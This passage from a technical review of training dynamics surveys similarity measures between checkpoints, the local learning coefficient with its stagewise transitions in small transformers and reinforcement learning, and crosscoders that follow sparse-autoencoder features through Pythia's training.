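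To look for a cause in the weights, the study also measured how many of the available dimensions each layer's output weights effectively use. Attention layers that use more of them tend to settle earlier, with a correlation of 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest. For MLP weights in the largest model, the correlation was only 0.11. These correlations come from a single family of models, and the study did not test whether changing the weights would change the speed of convergence, leaving that to future work.

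Two results from other methods support the same conclusion. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) built a sparse dictionary for each layer of three of these Pythia models every 10,000 steps and compared them with the final ones. The dictionaries for the first two layers stopped changing during the last third of training, earlier than those for the later layers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions became similar faster in larger models, although the similarity did not rise steadily throughout training.

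The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. First, Pythia's learning rate falls over most of training, so the parameters move less over time. That alone would make late checkpoints resemble the last one, although it would not explain why lower layers settle first. Second, the largest model in the comparison, with 2.8 billion parameters, is unusual for its family. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) used CKA to compare Pythia models and found that this model's middle layers were unlike those of every other Pythia model with at least a billion parameters. Including the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models would better test the claim that larger models settle faster.

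### Exceptions to the bottom-up order

The clearest exception comes from *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024), which used CKA to compare each layer with itself at every pair of sampled epochs (passes through the training data). Sharon and Dar trained two image classifiers, a residual network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT), mostly on CIFAR-10. Training usually lasted 4,000 epochs, continuing long after the networks labelled practically all the training images correctly. The learning rate was small and constant, which removes the problem with Pythia's schedule.

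Sharon and Dar plotted each layer's scores as a square map with training time on both axes. A bright block on the map marks a period when the representation stays much the same. In the vision transformer, the blocks had sharp edges and began and ended at about the same time in almost every layer. The layers therefore changed together instead of settling from the bottom up, which Sharon and Dar attribute to the strong influence of skip connections in that architecture. ResNet-18 also has skip connections, but its layers changed at different times and only some of them had clear blocks.

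The blocks were also more distinct with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all parameters, than with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Sharon and Dar match the blocks to three phases: learning general patterns, memorising atypical or mislabelled images, and changing further after the training images are fitted. Part of that match is circular, because they placed the boundary between the first two phases by hand, partly using the CKA maps. They defined the start of the third phase independently, as the epoch when training error falls below 0.1%.

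In very small networks, the usual order sometimes reverses, and the upper layer settles before the lower one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), a two-layer transformer learned to predict random sequences using statistics available only in the context. Its second layer seemed to learn first, as Bietti and colleagues had observed on a similar task. In Saphra and Lopez's two-layer LSTM, the lower layer also settled slightly later.

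A recent claim of top-down change is easier to reconcile with the usual pattern. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting and addition and measured the effective number of dimensions that each layer's activations occupy. This number dropped sharply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. In all 32 combinations of task and model, the drop was largest in the layers nearest the output. Billa describes the collapse as top-down, but these results concern how far each layer collapsed, not how soon it reached its final state. The layers that change most early on may well be the last to settle.

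### Why lower layers might settle first

*Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes the faster convergence of lower layers to flatter minima for their parameters, which make their gradients steadier and so speed up learning. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reviews this and other explanations and notes that some contradict each other. Lower layers may stop changing because they have reached a good state, or because the gradients reaching them have become too weak to change them. Freeze Training cannot distinguish these cases, since freezing a layer would do little harm in either.

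A third possibility is that the comparison itself partly produces the order. A layer's activations depend on its own parameters and on those of every layer below. While a lower layer is still changing, the representations in the layers above it may change too, even if their own parameters are fixed. The upper layers' representations could therefore settle later than the lower layers' even if their parameters did not.

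Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, give a rough idea of how much depth alone can affect a similarity score. They trained one language model on Amazon reviews from five product categories and another on book reviews only. Both started from the same random weights, and after every epoch they compared corresponding layers with SVCCA. The scores started at 1 and fell as the models diverged, with lower scores in higher layers. For the book reviews, the gap between the first and last layers was 0.428. They then compared ten untrained networks with random weights and still found a gap of 0.139, so about a third of the original gap could be an effect of depth.

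*Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also provides evidence that upper layers themselves keep learning. It calculates how much each group of parameters contributed to the fall in the loss, without using activations. In its translation models, higher layers generally contributed more than lower ones at every stage of training. Changing inputs cannot explain this, because the calculation counts only the movement of each layer's own parameters.

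### Finding changes that nobody was looking for

Similarity measures are useful even though the bottom-up order is not universal. Researchers found the exceptions to that order because these measures cover the whole network at once. They show where and when representations change, on a single scale for all layers and checkpoints. When a set of probes gives flat scores, similarity measures can help show whether the network has stopped changing or is changing in a way that the probes miss.

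Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model shows the benefit of comparing representations without labels. CKA maps revealed that it differed from its neighbours, although no one had a theory predicting this or had labelled a property on which they differed. The other models began with a block of three similar layers and this one with a block of two, so the difference started very early in the network, but the maps could not show what caused it.

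Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier deeper by repeating its layers. At eight times the original depth, CKA showed that more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's, which suggested that they added nothing. The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the activations of each layer. The accuracy of these classifiers stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the extra layers added nothing.

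Layers can also be compared with one another at the same checkpoint. *Logic Before Language* (2026) did this throughout the pretraining of language models. Many layers were alike at early checkpoints, but they later separated into groups, with high similarity within each group and lower similarity between groups. The groups were clearest in models that had first trained on formal logical derivations, and this difference remained at the end of training. CKA can also locate changes during fine-tuning. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour* cites work by Merchant and colleagues in which fine-tuning BERT, an earlier language model, for a specific task mainly changed its top layers.

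These comparisons take little compute. Collecting the activations for all the analyses in *Tending Towards Stability* took about 24 hours on one GPU, with no annotation and no classifier to train. The scores need a baseline, though, because a high score between two models doesn't prove that they learned the same thing. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612).

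### The final checkpoint as the yardstick

Comparing every checkpoint with the last one is convenient, but the resulting curve shows only how close a layer is to its final state, not how it got there. Structure that the network builds and later discards appears only as a difference from the final checkpoint, so the curve doesn't separate it from structure the network has not built yet.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the final one can hide changes during training. In a hypothetical example, a layer's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions with equal variance: $a$ and $b$ at an early checkpoint, $a$ and $c$ in the middle of training, and $a$ and $d$ at the end, where $b$, $c$ and $d$ are also uncorrelated with each other. The early and middle checkpoints both score 0.5 against the final one under both SVCCA and CKA. The similarity curve is therefore flat between them, although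 the layer has replaced half of its representation, and it doesn't show that $c$ ever appeared. Comparing the early and middle checkpoints directly also gives 0.5, which reveals the change because identical representations would score 1.

Comparing all pairs of checkpoints solves this problem, but a Pythia model with 154 checkpoints then requires 11,781 comparisons per layer instead of 153. Zhao and colleagues avoided using the endpoint as a reference by comparing two models at the same stage of training. This shows when the models diverge, but a change that happens in both at once may not show up.

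Sharon and Dar's maps of similarity between all pairs of checkpoints show a case in which comparing each checkpoint only with the final one would mislead. The first layer of ResNet-18 had high similarity scores throughout training with Adam, so it appeared to change little. But once the network had fitted its training images, the layer's representation became more similar to its random starting point than to its state at the epochs with the best accuracy on new images. The untrained layer would therefore look closer to fully trained than the layer from those epochs.

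Sharon and Dar found this drift back only in wide enough networks, and did not find it with SGD or in the vision transformer. It also disappeared when they effectively switched off Adam's adjustment for each parameter, which suggests that the drift requires this adjustment.

They checked the result with a second measure. At each epoch they trained a linear probe on the layer to predict an image's class, then counted how often the probes from two epochs predicted the same class on a large set of points in the space of possible images. This measure also showed the first layer returning towards its random state, but only temporarily, and by the end of training the layer could again differ from its starting point. The probes also showed much larger changes in that layer than CKA had.

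## The local learning coefficient: dividing training into stages by the shape of the loss

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the loss around a single checkpoint's parameters, so it can change even when the network's outputs stay the same. SVCCA and CKA instead compare the activations of two checkpoints.

### Counting nearby parameters with a low loss

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a model's whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single parameter setting.

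Their definition starts from a local minimum $w^*$, where the loss is no higher than at any setting close by. Choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$ and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of $L(w^*)$. The volume $V(\epsilon)$ of this set shrinks as the tolerance does:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a positive constant, and the multiplicity $m$ is a positive whole number. When $m=1$, the logarithmic factor disappears. A low $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearby settings still meet a strict tolerance.

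Two losses with a single parameter and a minimum at zero show the difference:

- For the loss $w^2$, the settings within $\epsilon$ run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$.
- For the loss $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$.

Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shortens the interval for $w^2$ by a factor of 100 and the interval for $w^4$ by a factor of only 10. Lau and colleagues also express the LLC in bits. Halving the tolerance adds $\lambda$ bits to the information needed to specify the parameters, which is half a bit for $w^2$ and a quarter of a bit for $w^4$.

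When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their contributions to the LLC add up. A loss that is quadratic in all $d$ parameters has an LLC of $d/2$, and a parameter with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The LLC is therefore a kind of effective parameter count, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as a measure of effective local complexity. It does not measure curvature. The loss $100w^2$ has a narrower valley than $w^2$ but the same LLC, because for both losses the interval where the loss is below $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{1/2}$.

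Degeneracy often arises because weights multiply one another. The simplest case is a network with output $w_1 w_2 x$. If the correct output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to $w_1^2 w_2^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. In the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, the region where $w_1^2 w_2^2 \le \epsilon$ has area $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)$. So $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, while a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ would give $\lambda = 1$.

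Lau and colleagues prove that describing the same network with different parameters does not change its LLC, as long as the change of parameters is smooth and invertible.

### Estimating the LLC from samples

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample settings near $w^*$ and measure how much higher their loss is on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}_w\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\,\big].$$

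Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, is normally $1/\log n$. The expectation is over settings drawn with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The first term favours settings with a low loss. The second pulls the samples towards $w^*$, with a strength set by $\gamma$.

Without the pull, both one-parameter examples can be checked by hand. For the loss $w^2$, the density is a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average of $w^2$ is that variance, so

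$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\cdot\frac{1}{2n\beta} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

For $w^4$, write $s = n\beta$ and let $Z(s)=\int e^{-s w^4}dw$. Substituting $u = s^{1/4}w$ gives $Z(s)=s^{-1/4}Z(1)$. The average of $w^4$ is then

$$-\frac{d}{ds}\log Z(s) = \frac{1}{4s},$$

and multiplying by $s$ gives $\hat\lambda = 1/4$. Both results match the volume definition.

For a real network, researchers draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

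$$w_{\tau+1} = w_\tau - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_\tau) + \gamma\,(w_\tau - w^*)\Big] + \mathcal{N}(0,\eta),$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on a small random batch and $\eta$ sets both the step size and the variance of the added noise. The gradient pushes the parameters towards a lower loss, the middle term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise makes them wander. The estimate uses the average loss along this path, and each step costs about as much as a training step.

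Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. These are the most realistic networks whose true learning coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate in networks with up to 100 million parameters, both at minima the researchers constructed and at minima found by training.

Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached the same training loss, zero, but their LLCs differed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. No one knows the true LLC of such a network, and the researchers recommend comparing estimates only between models that share most of their set-up, as checkpoints from one training run do.

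### The free energy formula and why it suggests stages

The argument that learning should move in stages comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It assigns a probability to every setting and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. The probability of a region $U$ around a minimum $w^*$ is proportional to $e^{-F_n(U)}$, where $F_n(U)$ is the region's free energy. For large $n$, singular learning theory gives

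$$F_n(U) \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

A low loss and a low LLC both reduce the free energy and so make a region more probable. The loss matters more as the amount of data increases, because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$. A simple solution with a mediocre loss can therefore be more probable than a complex, accurate one when there is little data, and less probable when there is more.

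Suppose that region A has a loss of 1.00 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.95 and an LLC of 50. Their free energies are equal when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{50-10}{1.00-0.95} = 800,$$

which happens at about 7,100 examples. Because probability depends exponentially on free energy, the switch is abrupt. A hundred examples before that point, the formula favours A by about 80 to 1, and a hundred examples after it, B by about the same odds. The loss of the preferred solution drops at the switch and its LLC jumps.

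A learner that passes through several such switches would show long plateaus separated by rapid changes, with the loss falling and the LLC rising at each change. But gradient descent follows a single path through parameter space and does not compare distant regions. Nobody has derived its behaviour from the free energy formula, so experiments are needed to determine whether a training run shows this pattern.

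### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in two small transformers. An earlier version of the title had "Drives" in place of "and". The newer title suits the evidence better, because Hoogland and colleagues show that changes in the LLC roughly coincide with changes in the models, and leave the question of cause to future work.

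Their language model has 3.4 million parameters in two attention-only layers with eight heads each. They chose this design because Olsson and colleagues had already studied induction circuits in similar models. The model trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The learning rate was constant, so a falling learning rate cannot explain the levelling-off late in training, though it might in Pythia. The researchers saved a checkpoint every ten steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most analyses, which is frequent enough to separate changes that would fall between two Pythia checkpoints.

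To find the boundaries, they fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A boundary is a point where this slope is zero. If the curve only flattens between two rises, its slope may not quite reach zero, so the procedure also accepts slopes within a set tolerance of zero. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic scale and this tolerance. After the researchers choose these, the procedure finds the boundaries automatically.

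| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads; better use of long contexts |
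| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No change identified |

The last column comes from separate measurements. For bigrams, the researchers counted how often each token follows every other token in the training data and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions. The predictions moved close to the bigram frequencies during the first stage. At this point the model did not use word order beyond the current token, and setting its position information to zero barely changed the loss. From step 900 onwards, doing so made the loss much higher.

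In the second stage, the model became much better at finishing common sequences of tokens, such as those that spell "Linux" and "Python". The researchers compared its loss on the last token of 1,000 such sequences with its loss at the same position in ordinary text. This comparison rules out the possibility that the model had only become better at using context in general.

They tracked the induction circuit using sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. They measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token and to earlier copies of the current token. Two heads in the first layer began to attend to the previous token in the third stage, and did so more strongly in the fourth. Two heads in the second layer began to attend to earlier copies in the fourth stage. During that stage, the loss at the 500th token of a text also fell relative to the loss at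 the 50th, an improvement that Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads.

These matches are less exact than they appear in the table. The heads that later formed the circuit began reading from and writing to the same directions near the start of the second stage, thousands of steps before this showed in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. The researchers also knew from earlier work which changes to look for in a model of this type.

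The fall of the LLC in the third stage is harder to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may reflect interaction between heads, but they did not establish a mechanism. As a control, they trained a one-layer model, which cannot form the induction circuit. Its LLC also fell, between steps 400 and 900, which is evidence against treating the fall as a sign of that circuit. In both models, a small bump in the loss followed the fall.

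In five runs with different random starting parameters and batches, the first four stages appeared every time. In three of the runs, the fifth stage split into two. The fall in the third stage is small, but it recurred in all five runs, which is evidence that the fall is real.

### A regression model that becomes simpler

The second model has about 52,000 parameters and learns a task with a known best solution. Each input sequence contains up to eight pairs of numbers $(x_k, y_k)$, where $x_k$ is a list of four numbers and

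$$y_k = t\cdot x_k + \text{noise}.$$

The hidden vector $t$ changes from one sequence to the next. To predict $y_k$ well, the model has to work out $t$ from the earlier pairs in the same sequence.

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned to predict about zero for every input |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the earlier pairs |
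| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It became worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights fell to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No change identified |

Zero is the best guess for a model that ignores the earlier pairs, because the hidden vectors average to zero. The regression model therefore began with the best prediction it could make without context, much as the language model began with bigrams. All five runs, each with a different random seed, showed the same five stages. The learning rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell, and no stage boundary lies near that step.

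The strongest evidence that the LLC is useful comes from steps 40,000 to 320,000. The LLC fell by 56, while the loss improved by only 0.12, which by itself would suggest slow refinement. Over the same steps, the model kept improving on typical sequences but became less reliable on inputs larger than those it usually saw. A researcher watching only the loss would have had no reason to test large inputs.

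Changes in the weights may explain this. The model multiplies each of its 64 final activations by a separate weight before computing its prediction. Many of these weights fell to zero, so the prediction came to depend on only a handful of activations. If a scaling weight and the offset added after it are both exactly zero, the next layer receives zero in place of that activation, and the weight it applies to this zero can take any value without affecting the loss. Each parameter freed in this way lowers the LLC by $1/2$ if the loss was previously quadratic in that parameter. The scaling weights shrank even though the researchers used neither weight decay, which discourages large weights, nor dropout, which discourages reliance on particular units.

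Hoogland and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture. The weights became very small but not exactly zero, and nobody knows how small a weight must be before it counts as unused. The free energy formula accounts for only part of the pattern. It favours the solution with the lower LLC when two have equal loss, but an ideal Bayesian learner would not have moved to the one with the higher LLC first.

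### What the LLC adds to curvature

Before the LLC, researchers usually described the shape of the loss near a checkpoint with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measures curvature. The Hessian misses some forms of degeneracy. For example, the second derivative of $w^4$ is zero at $w=0$, as it is for a parameter that has no effect on the loss. The LLC distinguishes these cases because the first parameter adds $1/4$ to it and the second adds 0. It also distinguishes the losses $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which have LLCs of $1/2$ and $1/4$ at the origin, although both Hessians are zero there.

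Hoogland and colleagues tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and its trace (the sum of all its eigenvalues) as the regression model trained. These statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000, curvature rose while the LLC was falling. The researchers' explanation is that the few directions of steepest curvature dominate the Hessian statistics, whereas the LLC depends on how many directions are flat or nearly flat. They did not report the same comparison for the language model, where an independent check would be more valuable because the loss curve shows the boundaries less clearly.

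The LLC also misses some changes. During the regression model's long second stage, its abilities to use the first few pairs and later pairs developed on different schedules. Its ability to use later pairs stopped improving around step 23,000, in the middle of the stage, but the LLC curve has no plateau there. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce separate stages. Later work estimates the LLC for parts of a network, such as single attention heads, to track development in more detail.

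### Checkpoints that are not minima and samplers that need tuning

The definition of the LLC applies at a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is not at one, since its loss is still falling. Suppose that near a checkpoint the loss slopes downwards, changing by $s$ for each unit of some parameter $w$. The samples drift downhill and reach a lower loss than the checkpoint itself. With the pull included, the estimator gives

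$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta s)^2}{\gamma},$$

a negative number, although a true LLC is always positive. A stronger pull makes this error smaller.

A strong pull causes a different error, however. For the loss $w^2$ with the pull included, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta}{2n\beta+\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma = 2n\beta$, the estimate equals $1/4$, which is the correct value for $w^4$. For the loss $aw^2$, the estimate approaches $1/2$ as $a$ grows. The pull therefore makes the estimate depend on curvature, although the LLC itself does not.

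For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues set $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$. With these values, a direction along which the loss is $w^2$ counts for less than half its true share. The standard choice of $n\beta = n/\log n$ would have been about 324,000 for the 5 million training sequences. They used the much smaller value because the standard one requires such small steps that the sampler needs longer chains and larger batches. The smaller value also lets the samples spread further. Since $\hat\lambda$ is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss, the increase of 26.4 in the first stage means that this average rise grew by about 1.2 nats over the stage. The LLC is defined for a vanishingly small rise in loss, so the estimates are best read as a measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes of a certain size, and their absolute values are weak evidence about the true LLC.

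Tuning the sampler is partly a matter of judgement. Hoogland and colleagues recommend a step size large enough for the estimate to level off within each chain but small enough to avoid numerical failure. The pull towards the checkpoint's weights should be as weak as possible without letting the samples drift to a better solution nearby. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses the LLC to track small transformers during training, gives a similar rule that the samples should cover the whole minimum but not reach neighbouring minima. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so researchers have to test them at several points in the run.

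Outside critics have objected to the same features. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume, partly to avoid what it calls the "ad-hoc" pull and the many passes through the data that SGLD needs. Estimating the LLC takes considerable computation even for small models. Training the two-layer language model took about 6 hours on one GPU, and estimating its LLC across all checkpoints took about 200. For the additional runs, which used fewer chains, estimation took about as long as training.

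Despite these problems, the curves for both models are stable. For the regression model, changing the batch size made little difference, and neither did increasing the dataset size beyond a certain point. Repeating the estimates with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The drops of 12.3 and 44.1 are well above that, but the rise of 3.56 in the last stage is below it. It is still not known why the estimator works away from a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that it may measure the LLC of a different function that has a minimum, or another point of zero slope, at the current parameters.

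### Rising complexity in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards rather than by imitating correct answers. It learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to this case. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the reward the policy earns, and $n$ now counts recorded attempts at the task.

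The proof assumes that no single attempt can earn more than the best average reward achievable from its starting point. This holds if actions have fixed consequences and the network can represent a best policy. For a suboptimal policy at which training might pause, the formula needs a further condition that researchers must check case by case. As with the original theory, the result describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and its exact relation to gradient descent is unknown.

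Elliott and colleagues tested the resulting prediction in a simple game. A simulated mouse moves through an empty 11-by-11 grid towards a piece of cheese. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of games and in a random square in the rest. The network usually went through three phases. It first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left corner and took the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

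The researchers identified the phases from the policy alone, by measuring how far it was from each of these behaviours. Hoogland and colleagues, by contrast, had used the LLC to define the stages that it was meant to track. In 25 independently trained networks, the LLC estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC rose, as the theory predicted.

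The timing of the transitions also fits the formula. The researchers varied the discount rate, which controls how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The closer this rate is to 1, the less a network gains from shorter routes, so leaving the first phase reduces regret by less. The formula therefore predicts a later transition, and the networks did take longer to reach the second phase. In some settings they skipped it. But a smaller gain would probably also slow ordinary gradient descent, so this result is not specific to the Bayesian explanation.

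In every run of the grid game, the LLC declined gradually during the third phase. The policy and the regret hardly changed, so the network was finding a simpler way to encode behaviour it had already learned, and a test of its behaviour would have shown almost nothing. The regression model's LLC also fell late in training, but its behaviour on large inputs changed as well.

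## Crosscoders: following individual features from checkpoint to checkpoint

A crosscoder gives each of thousands of features its own curve through training, whereas an LLC curve has one number per checkpoint for the whole network. Researchers can therefore track features for plural subjects, magazines and repeated variable names separately.

### Why separate dictionaries are hard to match

Crosscoders developed from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers use on a single network. An SAE rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, each of which represents a feature. It learns the dictionary together with an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active on each token. A layer with 768 units can have tens of thousands of features because only a few are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than single units,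 which tend to respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

The simplest way to study features during training is to fit one SAE to each checkpoint and compare the dictionaries. Features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 512 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 512 in the next. Researchers have to match features by how similar their directions are, or by how often they are active on the same tokens.

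This pairing often fails even when the network has not changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. It pairs the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, only 30% of the features had a close counterpart. Many of the others were easy to interpret, so each SAE had missed real features that the other found. If a feature has no counterpart at the next checkpoint, the network may have lost it, or the second SAE may not have learned it.

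The share of matching features also depends on how long the SAEs train. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts two features as a match when the cosine similarity between their directions exceeds 0.9. For SAEs with different seeds, the share of matches rose during training but had reached only 0.198 after about 200 million activations. For two SAEs that started from the same parameters but saw the data in a different order, the share was higher but fell to 0.300 during training.

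### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning all the dictionaries together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and Ge and colleagues adapted it to training checkpoints. For a token $x$, let $a_t(x)$ be the layer's activation vector at checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder computes

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_t\,a_t(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a_t(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_{i,t}+c_t.$$

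Each checkpoint has its own encoder weights $W_t$, and the encoder adds the outputs from all checkpoints to get the shared activation $f_i(x)$ of each feature $i$. The function $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. The feature's decoder vector at checkpoint $t$ is $d_{i,t}$, and $b$ and $c_t$ are constant offsets. The direction and length of $d_{i,t}$ can change during training while the feature's index $i$ stays the same.

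The crosscoder learns by minimising

$$\sum_t \lVert a_t(x)-\hat a_t(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_{i,t}\rVert\big).$$

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $\Omega$ is an increasing function and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The product $f_i(x)\lVert d_{i,t}\rVert$ is the length of the feature's contribution at that checkpoint. If the penalty depended on $f_i(x)$ alone, training could reduce it without making the activations any sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

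He and colleagues point out that, because of the same freedom to rescale, the shape of a feature's decoder-norm curve is meaningful but its height alone is not. Researchers therefore usually divide each curve by its maximum before comparing features.

Crosscoders take a lot of compute and memory because each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder. A crosscoder with 98,304 features for 32 checkpoints of a 768-unit layer has about 4.8 billion weights, roughly thirty times as many as the 160-million-parameter model that contains the layer.

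### How an absent feature gets a decoder norm of zero

A small example shows why the decoder norm can indicate whether a feature is present. Suppose that a feature responds to French text and has an activation of 1 on every French token. At some checkpoint, the activations on those tokens contain a component of size $c$ along the feature's direction that no other feature explains. With the simplest penalty, $\Omega(z)=z$, known as L1, a decoder norm of $r$ costs

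$$(c-r)^2+\lambda r.$$

The cost is lowest at $r=c-\lambda/2$, or at $r=0$ if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, four checkpoints might give these results:

| Training step | Component in the activations ($c$) | Best decoder norm without the penalty | Best decoder norm with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
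| 143,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

At step 512, keeping a norm of 0.10 would remove an error of 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.04, so the crosscoder's loss is lower with a norm of zero. This is useful if the component of 0.10 is a chance correlation, which a layer with hundreds of dimensions will often contain. But if the network had already begun to represent French, the penalty hides the first sign of it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives the L1 penalty for crosscoders that compare a network after successive tasks, and describes the same push towards zero for features that some versions of the network lack.

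Ge and colleagues use a different penalty, setting $\Omega$ to the hyperbolic tangent. This function levels off at 1, so it penalizes a strong contribution hardly more than a moderate one. They also penalize features more if they are active very often. A feature contributes at a checkpoint only if its activation multiplied by its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold. As a side effect, absent features keep a small positive norm instead of reaching exactly zero.

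### What 32 checkpoints of Pythia show

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on middle layers of two Pythia models, layer 6 of the 160-million-parameter model and layer 16 of the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The 32 checkpoints they used include all 20 that Pythia offers before step 10,000. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a large public text collection, and trained an ordinary SAE on each checkpoint for comparison. Although the crosscoder uses one set of activations for all checkpoints, it reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as the SAE fitted to that checkpoint alone, with a similar number of active features.

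Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the random network at step 0. These typically responded to a single token, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at many different times. Within a single training run, some emergent features formed abruptly and others gradually. In the first two layers of the smaller model, most features were present from the start.

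Emergent features tended to last. Most had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This threshold is demanding, because even a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%).

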